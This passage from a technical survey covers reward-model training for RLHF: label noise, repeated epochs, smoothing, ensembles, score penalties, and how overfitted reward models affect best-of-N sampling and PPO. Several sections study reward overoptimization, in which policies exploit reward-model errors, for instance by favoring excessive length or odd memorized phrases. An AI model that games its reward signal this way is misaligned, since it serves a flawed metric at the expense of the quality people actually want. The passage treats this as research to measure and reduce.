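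Other researchers have tried to keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) uses a reward model to label new comparisons, but keeps only the confident labels. It explains that using all of them would just reproduce the original model. *Spread Preference Annotation* (2024) softens labels that look noisy. It detects them with a separate, "de-coupled" check, because a model trained from the one that produced the labels may be bad at detecting their errors.

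Two methods from 2026 retrain the reward model in rounds. *PerSPL* (2026), which trains reward models for individual users, keeps human labels fixed and updates only the labels that the model has added to other comparisons. Each round starts with a freshly initialized reward model, so what the previous one memorized can't carry over through its weights. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), which trains reward models that judge images as well as text, reverses some labels that look wrong, discards comparisons that still disagree with the trained model, and retrains on the rest. Discarding those comparisons removes noise, but also the examples most likely to reveal the model's own errors.

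### Adoption

Developers have cited IDS more for its account of overfitting than for its solution. For example, Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* and *RLBFF* cite its evidence of overfitting but use ordinary labels.

IDS is also missing from comparisons where it would fit. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* tested its method against 14 others for handling noisy labels, including Label Wave but not IDS. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied policies that exploit a reward model's flaws. They compared their approach with ordinary training, a model that scores length separately and one that adds a text-generation loss, but not with IDS.

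No independent replication of IDS with human labels and a large reward model seems to have appeared by late 2026. This may be partly because stopping after one epoch takes less compute than training for several and needs no extra code.

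## Fixed label smoothing, cleaner data and limits on the model

Other remedies soften the labels once before training, correct or replace the data, or restrict the network. Researchers usually test them at a single training length. Such a test can show that a remedy improves a reward model, but not that it makes a second epoch worthwhile.

### The margin that fixed smoothing aims at

Fixed label smoothing replaces every label of 1 with 1 − ε and every 0 with ε, where ε is a small constant. Unlike in IDS, the labels then stay the same throughout training. For a comparison with margin m, the loss becomes

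−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − ε), which is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε. The best margin is therefore

m = log((1 − ε) / ε)

With ε = 0.05, this is log 19, or about 2.9. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, write the same loss as −log σ(m) + εm, which is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty proportional to the margin. The penalty pushes every margin down with constant strength ε, which outweighs the upward push from the Bradley–Terry loss once the margin exceeds about 2.9.

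A finite target doesn't guarantee a low held-out loss. Suppose a reward model memorizes all its training labels, so that every margin reaches the target, and suppose its margins on new pairs are just as large but only 70% have the right sign:

| ε | Target margin | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 2.07 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.16 | 1.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

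With ε at 0.1 or below, the held-out loss still ends up above 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every response the same score. The loss is lowest when ε equals the held-out error rate, which is 30% here. A small ε therefore limits how far the loss can rise in later epochs but doesn't prevent the rise.

### What smoothing did for accuracy

GRAM is a generative reward model that compares two responses and outputs A or B. Its margin is the difference between the network's scores for those two tokens. Wang and colleagues trained it for one epoch on 400,000 comparisons, with label smoothing at ε = 0.1. In a 3-billion-parameter version, smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on held-out comparisons from the same collection, and from 82.1% to 83.6% on RewardBench. Smoothing only between A and B worked better than the standard method, which apparently spreads ε over the whole vocabulary.

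Shrinking all the margins by the same factor can't change which response scores higher, so smoothing must have changed what the network learned as well as its confidence.

The best ε depended on the test data. For the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy on the familiar collection peaked at 71.9% with ε = 0.01, while RewardBench accuracy peaked at 85.1% with ε = 0.1. A developer tuning ε on comparisons from the training source would have chosen too little smoothing for unfamiliar prompts. These gains all came within one epoch. The experiments didn't include a scalar reward model with smoothed labels.

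### Building labeler errors into the prediction

An older method makes a similar assumption about mistakes but applies it to the model's prediction. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained reward models for Atari games and simulated robots. People chose between video clips lasting one or two seconds. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random, because people sometimes slip even when one clip is far better. Half of all random answers are right, so this amounts to an error rate of 5%:

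P(first clip preferred) = 0.9 · σ(m) + 0.05

The predicted probability can never go below 5% or above 95%. This resembles label smoothing with ε = 0.05, but the two methods affect training differently. The table shows how strongly one comparison pushes its margin upward under each loss:

| Margin | Bradley–Terry loss | Smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
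| −1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2.94 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.043 | 0.006 |

Smoothing stops margins from growing past 2.94, but a label that contradicts the model still affects training almost as much as it would without smoothing. The random-answer assumption lets margins on correctly ordered pairs keep growing, but it limits the effect of a label that strongly contradicts the model to almost nothing.

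That weaker push should reduce the pressure to memorize mistakes, but only on pairs where the model is already very confident. At a margin of −1, it makes little difference. Like IDS, however, it does little to correct a model that is confidently wrong.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) replaces the fixed 10% share of random answers with a share c fitted to the data by cross-validation. It notes that Christiano and colleagues didn't explain how they chose 10%. If InstructGPT's labelers made mistakes on about 16% of comparisons, as estimated earlier, the matching value of c would be 32%.

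### Soft labels from several annotators

Fixed smoothing gives an obvious choice and a near tie the same label. With several annotators, a developer can use the share of votes for each response instead, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes. If three of five people prefer the first response, its label is 0.6 and the best margin is about 0.41. If all five prefer it, the label is 1 and the margin again has no limit. When the annotators' error rate ε is known, the label can become

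(1 − ε) · vote share + ε · (1 − vote share)

A unanimous vote with ε = 0.05 then gives 0.95. With one annotator, this is exactly fixed label smoothing.

When a person judged two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues gave each a soft label of 0.5, which pulls the margin toward zero. They left out pairs that the person couldn't compare. OpenAI dropped ties from InstructGPT's data, which removed comparisons that could have held margins down.

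Extra votes on the same comparison cost money that could buy new comparisons. If each annotator independently makes a mistake 16% of the time, a majority of three is wrong only 6.9% of the time. But random errors at rate e reduce the average signal in a label to 1 − 2e of its clean strength, so n noisy comparisons are worth roughly n · (1 − 2e)² clean ones. Three labels combined by majority vote on one comparison are therefore worth about 0.74 of a clean comparison, while one label on each of three comparisons gives the equivalent of about 1.39.

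By this estimate, a labeling budget is better spent on new comparisons than on repeated votes if prompts and responses cost little. Repeated votes make more sense for a validation set, or when a developer needs to know how strongly people prefer one response to another.

### Finding and correcting wrong labels

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses ten reward models in place of several annotators. The researchers trained all ten on the same comparisons, then averaged their margins for each comparison and called this average the preference strength. A negative value means the models tend to favor the response the labeler rejected, even after training on that label.

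The 20% of comparisons with the lowest strengths had negative values, and training on them alone made validation performance worse. The next 20% had strengths near zero, and a model trained on them alone reached only about 50% accuracy. The remaining comparisons were useful. The researchers flipped the labels that were probably wrong and used softened labels to reduce the influence of uncertain ones.

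This check depends on the models not having memorized the labels. A reward model that has memorized a wrong label gives it a positive margin, so the mistake looks like a clear preference. A developer could avoid this by dividing the data into parts and judging each part with models trained on the other parts. Even then, the vote would confirm any bias the labelers share.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests the reverse of correcting labels by randomly swapping them in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. An 86-million-parameter model stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels swapped, and fell to chance only when half were swapped.

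Swapping a random 10% of the labels probably added fewer than 10 percentage points of error, because it would also have corrected some labels that were already wrong. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, the error rate would rise only to 30%, and the 0.9-point drop would be the effect of five extra points of error.

Margins were more sensitive to swapped labels than accuracy was. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the small model's average margin, while halving that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model took about 33%. The correlation between score and response length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Cleaner labels might therefore make a reward model less dependent on length even where its accuracy barely changes.

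If noisy labels cause reward overfitting, correcting them should reduce the overfitting from longer training. Testing this directly would take four runs, with one and two epochs on both the original and the corrected labels.

### New comparisons instead of repeated ones

Two epochs on 100,000 comparisons take as many gradient steps as one epoch on 200,000, but the larger dataset provides more information. Stiennon and colleagues found that, for summaries, doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Llama 2's reward models were also still improving when the data ran out.

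Malik and colleagues gained more from adding the Skywork comparisons to Tulu's than from a second epoch. They also found that training on only part of either collection made their reward models worse. Quality mattered too, since the smaller, curated Skywork collection gave better scores than Tulu's.

Curation can also work at a much larger scale. Skywork's second generation of reward models, from 2025, drew on a pool of 40 million comparisons, and its developers kept about 26 million after human annotators and language models had checked the data. With that many comparisons, there is less reason to repeat any. The models' strong results can't be credited to the amount of data alone, because the checking also changed its quality.

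More data can also compensate for random mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the scaling trend seen with clean labels persisted after noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, although the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. By the rule used above, a set of labels with that error rate is only about as informative as a clean set 11% of its size.

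The guarantee that Im and Li proved for short training on noisy labels shows how this tolerance depends on the amount of data. It covers error rates up to

1/2 − (a constant that depends on the data) · √(log N / N)

where N is the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 shrinks the gap below one half by almost two-thirds. Repeating the data would leave N unchanged.

New text can help even without preference labels. Before training GRAM on preferences, Wang and colleagues trained it to write pairs of responses to each prompt. Leaving out this stage lowered RewardBench accuracy by 3.9 points. They later adapted GRAM to summaries with only 3,000 labeled comparisons and reached 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on 92,000. They used two epochs for the adaptation but didn't report a one-epoch version, so the result shows only that two epochs can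 work on a small dataset after this kind of earlier training.

A reward model can also be updated with examples from the policy it is used to train. *Fake it till You Make It* (2025) does this for image generation, using pictures from the latest version of the policy in each round. The reward model improved every round, but by less and less.

### Weight decay and dropout

Weight decay shrinks the network's weights slightly at each step, which discourages large weights that serve only a few examples. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) trained small networks on algorithmic tasks with 35% of the labels corrupted. Without regularization, the networks memorized the wrong labels but also solved new examples. Weight decay prevented this memorization while the networks still solved new examples, so they scored higher on test data than on training data. Dropout also prevented memorization.

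Weight decay is unlikely to do as much in a typical reward model, because training is short and the learning rate is low. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, each step's decay multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Over InstructGPT's 520 steps, the learning rates add up to about 0.0026. With λ = 0.1, decay would shrink each weight by only about 0.03% in the first epoch. A second epoch might double that, but the effect on memorization would still be almost zero.

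Christiano and colleagues adjusted the strength of their penalty on large weights to keep validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times training loss. They could increase the penalty if the gap grew too wide and relax it if the gap nearly disappeared. They also used dropout in some tasks. Their reward models kept training as new comparisons arrived and could revisit old ones many times. This is a useful precedent for controlling overfitting during longer training, but those networks were far smaller than language models and didn't start from pretrained weights.

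### Penalties on score size

A more direct way to limit margins is to penalize the scores themselves. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) adds α · r² to the training loss of a reward model for a placement task, where r is the score. If we apply this penalty to both responses in an isolated pair, their scores end up at m/2 and −m/2, and the margin stops growing when

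σ(−m) = α · m

This gives a margin of about 3.4 for α = 0.01 and 1.6 for α = 0.1. Unlike label smoothing, which pulls on every margin with the same strength, this penalty pulls harder as the scores grow.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* provides the clearest evidence that such penalties control the growth of scores during training. Its reward models learn from graded preferences, such as "slightly better" or "much better", and use learned thresholds to separate the grades. Scores reached extreme values on both training and evaluation data when there was no penalty on the thresholds, but stayed bounded with penalty strengths of 0.1 and 1. A penalty can therefore prevent one symptom of long training, though stable scores don't by themselves mean that accuracy improves with more epochs.

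Some similar-sounding penalties don't limit the margin. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in a pair. Scores of 100 and −100 sum to zero, so they incur no penalty even though the margin is 200. *BaseReward* left this penalty out of its default training. It also found that replacing the usual single-layer reward head with a two-layer one raised accuracy on a benchmark of image and text comparisons from 71.2% to 76.5%. Making the trainable part of a reward model as simple as possible is therefore not always best.

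### Restricting or sharing the network

The evidence that longer training can be safe is strongest for low-rank adapters, although the runs of two and five epochs described earlier were not compared with matching runs that trained all the weights. Freezing the network and training only its final part is a stricter limit. Wang and colleagues tested this in one-epoch runs. With an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 66.6% on familiar comparisons and rose from 74.1% to 74.9% on RewardBench. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell on both.

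Yang and colleagues proposed another approach, hidden-state regularization, which adds a language-modeling loss on the same internal states used to predict the reward. When Wang and colleagues tested it with one epoch of training, RewardBench accuracy rose from 74.1% to 77.4% for the larger scalar model but fell from 72.8% to 71.2% for the smaller one.

### Combining several reward models

Ensembles accept that individual reward models make mistakes and try to cancel them out. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models on 46,000 prompts. Within each group, the models differed only in the starting weights of their heads and the order of the data. A larger reward model supplied the labels, and in some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of them. They combined the five scores by taking the average,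 taking the minimum, or using

average score − λ · variance of the scores

Suppose four models score a response 2 and the fifth scores it 7. The average is 3 and the minimum is 2. The variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the last method gives a score of 1. A response can no longer get the highest score just because one model overrates it.

Ensembles improved the final result of best-of-N sampling over the average single model by up to about 75% with flipped labels, compared with about 30% without them. Simple averaging still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, while the other two methods avoided it. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

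Each model trained for five epochs, so ensembles can evidently be useful well beyond one epoch. But the researchers didn't compare these ensembles with ones trained for a single epoch, which might have done better. All five models also trained on the same wrong labels, so they may have memorized some of the same mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues reduced this overlap by training each model in their ensemble on a random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. Each sample left out about 37% of the data, which they used to validate that model. A wrong label would therefore be missing from the training data of roughly one model in three. However, each model also learns from fewer distinct comparisons. Coste and colleagues used all the data for every model because training on less gave higher validation loss.

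*WARM* (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models into one network, which avoids the extra computation of running an ensemble. This works when the models start from the same pretrained weights and remain similar enough to combine. Averaging tends to preserve features that all the runs learned and weaken details that only one run memorized. In tests with deliberately corrupted labels, the averaged network memorized fewer of the corrupted labels than an ensemble that averaged scores. On summaries, a policy trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model.

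Using checkpoints from one run provides variety with less compute than training separate reward models. In its image experiments, *Fake it till You Make It* combined scores from checkpoints saved at regular intervals, by averaging or voting, and generally got better results than with a single reward model. For a language-model reward model, including early checkpoints might reduce the effect of later memorization, but late ones could still skew the combined score.

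## What an overfitted reward model does to the policy

How much an overfitted reward model harms the policy depends partly on the kind of error overfitting causes. Inflated reward margins don't change best-of-N sampling but can alter policy training, while ranking errors can harm both. In the most relevant experiments, a reward model trained for too long did noticeably worse at best-of-N sampling, but PPO policies trained with it were about as good as those trained with the other reward models.

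### Inflated scores weaken the KL penalty

Suppose a second epoch multiplies all of a reward model's scores by c without changing any ranking. Best-of-N sampling then picks exactly the same responses. In policy training with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(c · r(x, y) / β)

Multiplying the scores by c therefore has the same effect as dividing β by c. Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often, and their scores differ by 0.85. At β = 0.5, the best policy picks the higher-scoring one 85% of the time. If the difference grows to 3, this rises to 99.8%, the same as if the difference had stayed at 0.85 and the developer had cut β to about 0.14.

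A developer can prevent this by rescaling the scores or retuning β. Without a KL penalty, the scale of the scores matters much less. Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without the penalty and expected rescaling to have little or no effect, because Adam largely cancels changes in the size of the loss.

### Ranking errors waste part of the optimization

Rescaling can't repair a wrong ranking. In the simplest case, a response's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. If a response scores s above average, Gao and colleagues show that its expected quality is above average by

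s · (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, only half of any gain in score is real. The same model gives the average benefit of best-of-16 sampling, measured here in standard deviations of true quality:

| Accuracy on random pairs | Variance of noise ÷ variance of quality | True gain from best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.77 |
| 85% | 0.25 | 1.58 |
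| 75% | 1 | 1.25 |
| 65% | 4 | 0.79 |

If overfitting lowered accuracy from 75% to 72%, the gain would shrink by about a tenth. But this kind of noise never makes true quality fall as N grows. That happens only if the errors get worse as optimization favors more unusual responses. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

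Memorization could cause both kinds of error. If a reward model has memorized an odd phrase from one winning response, the phrase will rarely appear in new responses, so it adds only a little noise to best-of-N sampling. Reinforcement learning could do more damage because it can make the phrase common if using it raises the score.

### How true quality rises and falls

In their 2022 experiments with gold rewards, Gao and colleagues trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and measured how far optimization can go before true quality declines. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gain in gold reward followed two formulas:

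best-of-N sampling: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement. For best-of-N sampling, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). With a unchanged, a 20% increase in b would reduce both the gain and the d at which quality peaks by about 17%. The best-of-N formula, chosen using values of N up to 1,000, also predicted the results up to 60,000.

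One of their examples shows such a decline. When asked what is full of holes but still holds water, a policy with best-of-10 sampling answered "A sponge". With best-of-100, the reward model chose a sentence about a tornado. It scored the tornado sentence 0.90 and the sponge answer 0.23, but the gold scores were −0.34 for the tornado and 0.48 for the sponge.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, since it ended the policy's drift sooner but didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

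They also trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons for four epochs instead of one, which changed the held-out loss from 0.686 to 0.684 and left the gold reward unchanged. One epoch on 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold reward. Repetition was therefore a poor substitute for new data, but the experiment doesn't show what overfitting does to a policy, because the held-out loss never got worse. These reward models were also barely better than chance, which corresponds to a loss of 0.693.

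### Policies trained against 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues ran a better test. They used PPO to train the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks, against 17 reward models. They also used the reward models to choose among 16 responses from the same starting policy on seven benchmarks. The table covers the same six Tulu reward models as the earlier comparison on human votes. The last two columns use different tasks, so they are not directly comparable.

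| Learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 1 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| 0.000003 (another run) | 1 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 53.0 |
| 0.00002 | 1 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 52.2 |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 51.2 |
| 0.00002 | 3 | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |

The reward model in the last row was clearly overtrained and scored only 49.8 on RewardBench 2. The policy trained against it with PPO still reached 60.2, within the range of 59.5 to 60.7 for the one-epoch reward models. Best-of-16 sampling was more sensitive to overtraining. At the same learning rate, its score fell from 51.5 with one epoch of reward model training to 48.0 with three. That 3.5-point drop is much larger than the 0.6-point difference between the two matching runs.

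Best-of-16 also separated two reward models that both scored 60.0 on RewardBench 2, one trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000003 and the other for three epochs at 0.000001. The three-epoch model did about two points worse at best-of-16 and had also done worse at predicting human votes. Repeating the data seems to have damaged its ranking in a way that RewardBench 2 didn't detect.

PPO may be less sensitive than best-of-N sampling because it combines the scores of many responses, so errors specific to individual responses partly cancel. Best-of-N sampling relies on one top-scoring response for each prompt. The benchmark tasks may also have left little room for differences to appear. The PPO results cluster around 60.3, the score of a Tulu model trained with DPO on the same preference data. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint over several training settings,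 so a policy that improved and then got worse would still score well.

PPO didn't work with every reward model. One that Malik and colleagues trained on flipped preferences raised the policy's score only to 56.4, although its best-of-16 result of 49.8 was better than the overtrained model's.

A mismatch between the reward model and the policy did far more harm than extra epochs. Three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had higher RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 scores than any in the table, but PPO reached only 54.5 to 56.4 with them. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Reward models that started from Tulu but trained only on Skywork comparisons, whose prompts differed from those in PPO, led to PPO scores of 58.5 after one epoch of reward-model training and 57.0 after two. That drop might mean extra epochs matter more on unfamiliar prompts, but two Llama reward models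 with identical settings differed by almost as much.

### Why the IDS experiments suggested more harm

The IDS experiments seem to suggest the opposite, because policies trained against ordinary reward models eventually lost true reward. But Zhu and colleagues and Malik and colleagues ran very different tests:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 125 million parameters | 8 billion parameters |
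| Strength of the KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Measure of quality | Scores from a 6-billion-parameter reward model | Nine benchmark tasks |
| Reported result | True reward throughout training | Best checkpoint |
| Comparison | Ordinary training and IDS | Different data, starting models and training settings |

At a penalty strength of 0.05, one extra point of reward can offset the penalty for a rise of 20 in a response's log probability, compared with a rise of 1,000 at a strength of 0.001. The reward models may have used different score scales, but the small policy could probably drift much further.

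The IDS comparison also used the best checkpoint from ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much worse the policy would have been with an overtrained reward model. To find out, researchers could train policies under a weak penalty against reward models trained for one and three epochs, and plot true quality throughout policy training.

### Accuracy and the spread of scores

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well policy training will go. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. They measured this spread as reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses drawn from the policy. The minimum time needed to raise true reward by a fixed amount grows in proportion to

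(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times as long.

An experiment tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with all the rewards put on the same scale. One artificial reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its rewards had a variance of only 0.111. Training with it raised true reward more slowly than training with ordinary reward models that ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly and had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. Early in training, an ordinary reward model could even raise true reward faster than training directly on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256.

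After one epoch of policy training, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the artificial one, so they don't imply that lower accuracy generally helps.

Overfitting might increase or reduce the useful spread. Multiplying all the scores by c multiplies their variance by c², but normalizing the scores removes that advantage. The useful spread then depends on whether the extra training separated the responses this policy tends to write or mostly widened gaps between responses it rarely writes. A wide spread doesn't help if the reward model ranks responses poorly. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its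 own score, but not in true reward.

Small gaps don't cause this problem for best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This fits the RewardBench 2 results, in which overtraining lowered the best-of-16 score but barely affected PPO. The explanation is unconfirmed because Malik and colleagues didn't report reward variance for those models.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

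Another way to limit overoptimization is to collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them, and train the policy again. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would add b · d · log k to the final gold reward if a and b stayed constant.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, each with preferences on 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labelers. The KL penalty was only 0.0001. In the first round, true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive, although some overoptimization remained and most methods gained little after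 the third.

Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones, a fixed-size sample or a combination of earlier reward models. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was also safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy, it failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

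Every reward model in these experiments trained for five epochs, and each round's model started from the same original checkpoint. The results show that new comparisons can make reward models considerably more robust even when each one trains for several epochs. They don't measure how much harm the repetition did, because the number of epochs never varied.

### Overoptimization without overfitting

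Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward-model training lowers the loss on a limited set of comparisons, and policy training raises an imperfect score. In the bandit example, a single mistaken comparison could cause both overfitting and overoptimization. But overoptimization can also happen without memorized label noise. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward model always labeled the response it scored higher as the winner, so the labels had no random errors, yet quality still rose and then fell.

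Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. These methods can still overfit their comparisons, so the result doesn't rule out overfitting as a contributing cause.

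Even a reward model that never repeats a comparison can support only a limited improvement. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The limit applies however the developer trains the reward model. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing K further doesn't raise the limit.

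The experiments in the same paper used one pass over M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and the best true reward from best-of-N sampling closely followed √(log M). Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √(log M) by only 12%, and a second epoch doesn't raise it at all because it adds no new comparisons.

Overfitting can make overoptimization worse by adding noise to the reward model's rankings, which gives the policy more mistakes to exploit, or by inflating the scores, which weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Overfitting doesn't explain biases that the labelers share, such as a preference for long answers, because a reward model can learn these in a single epoch.
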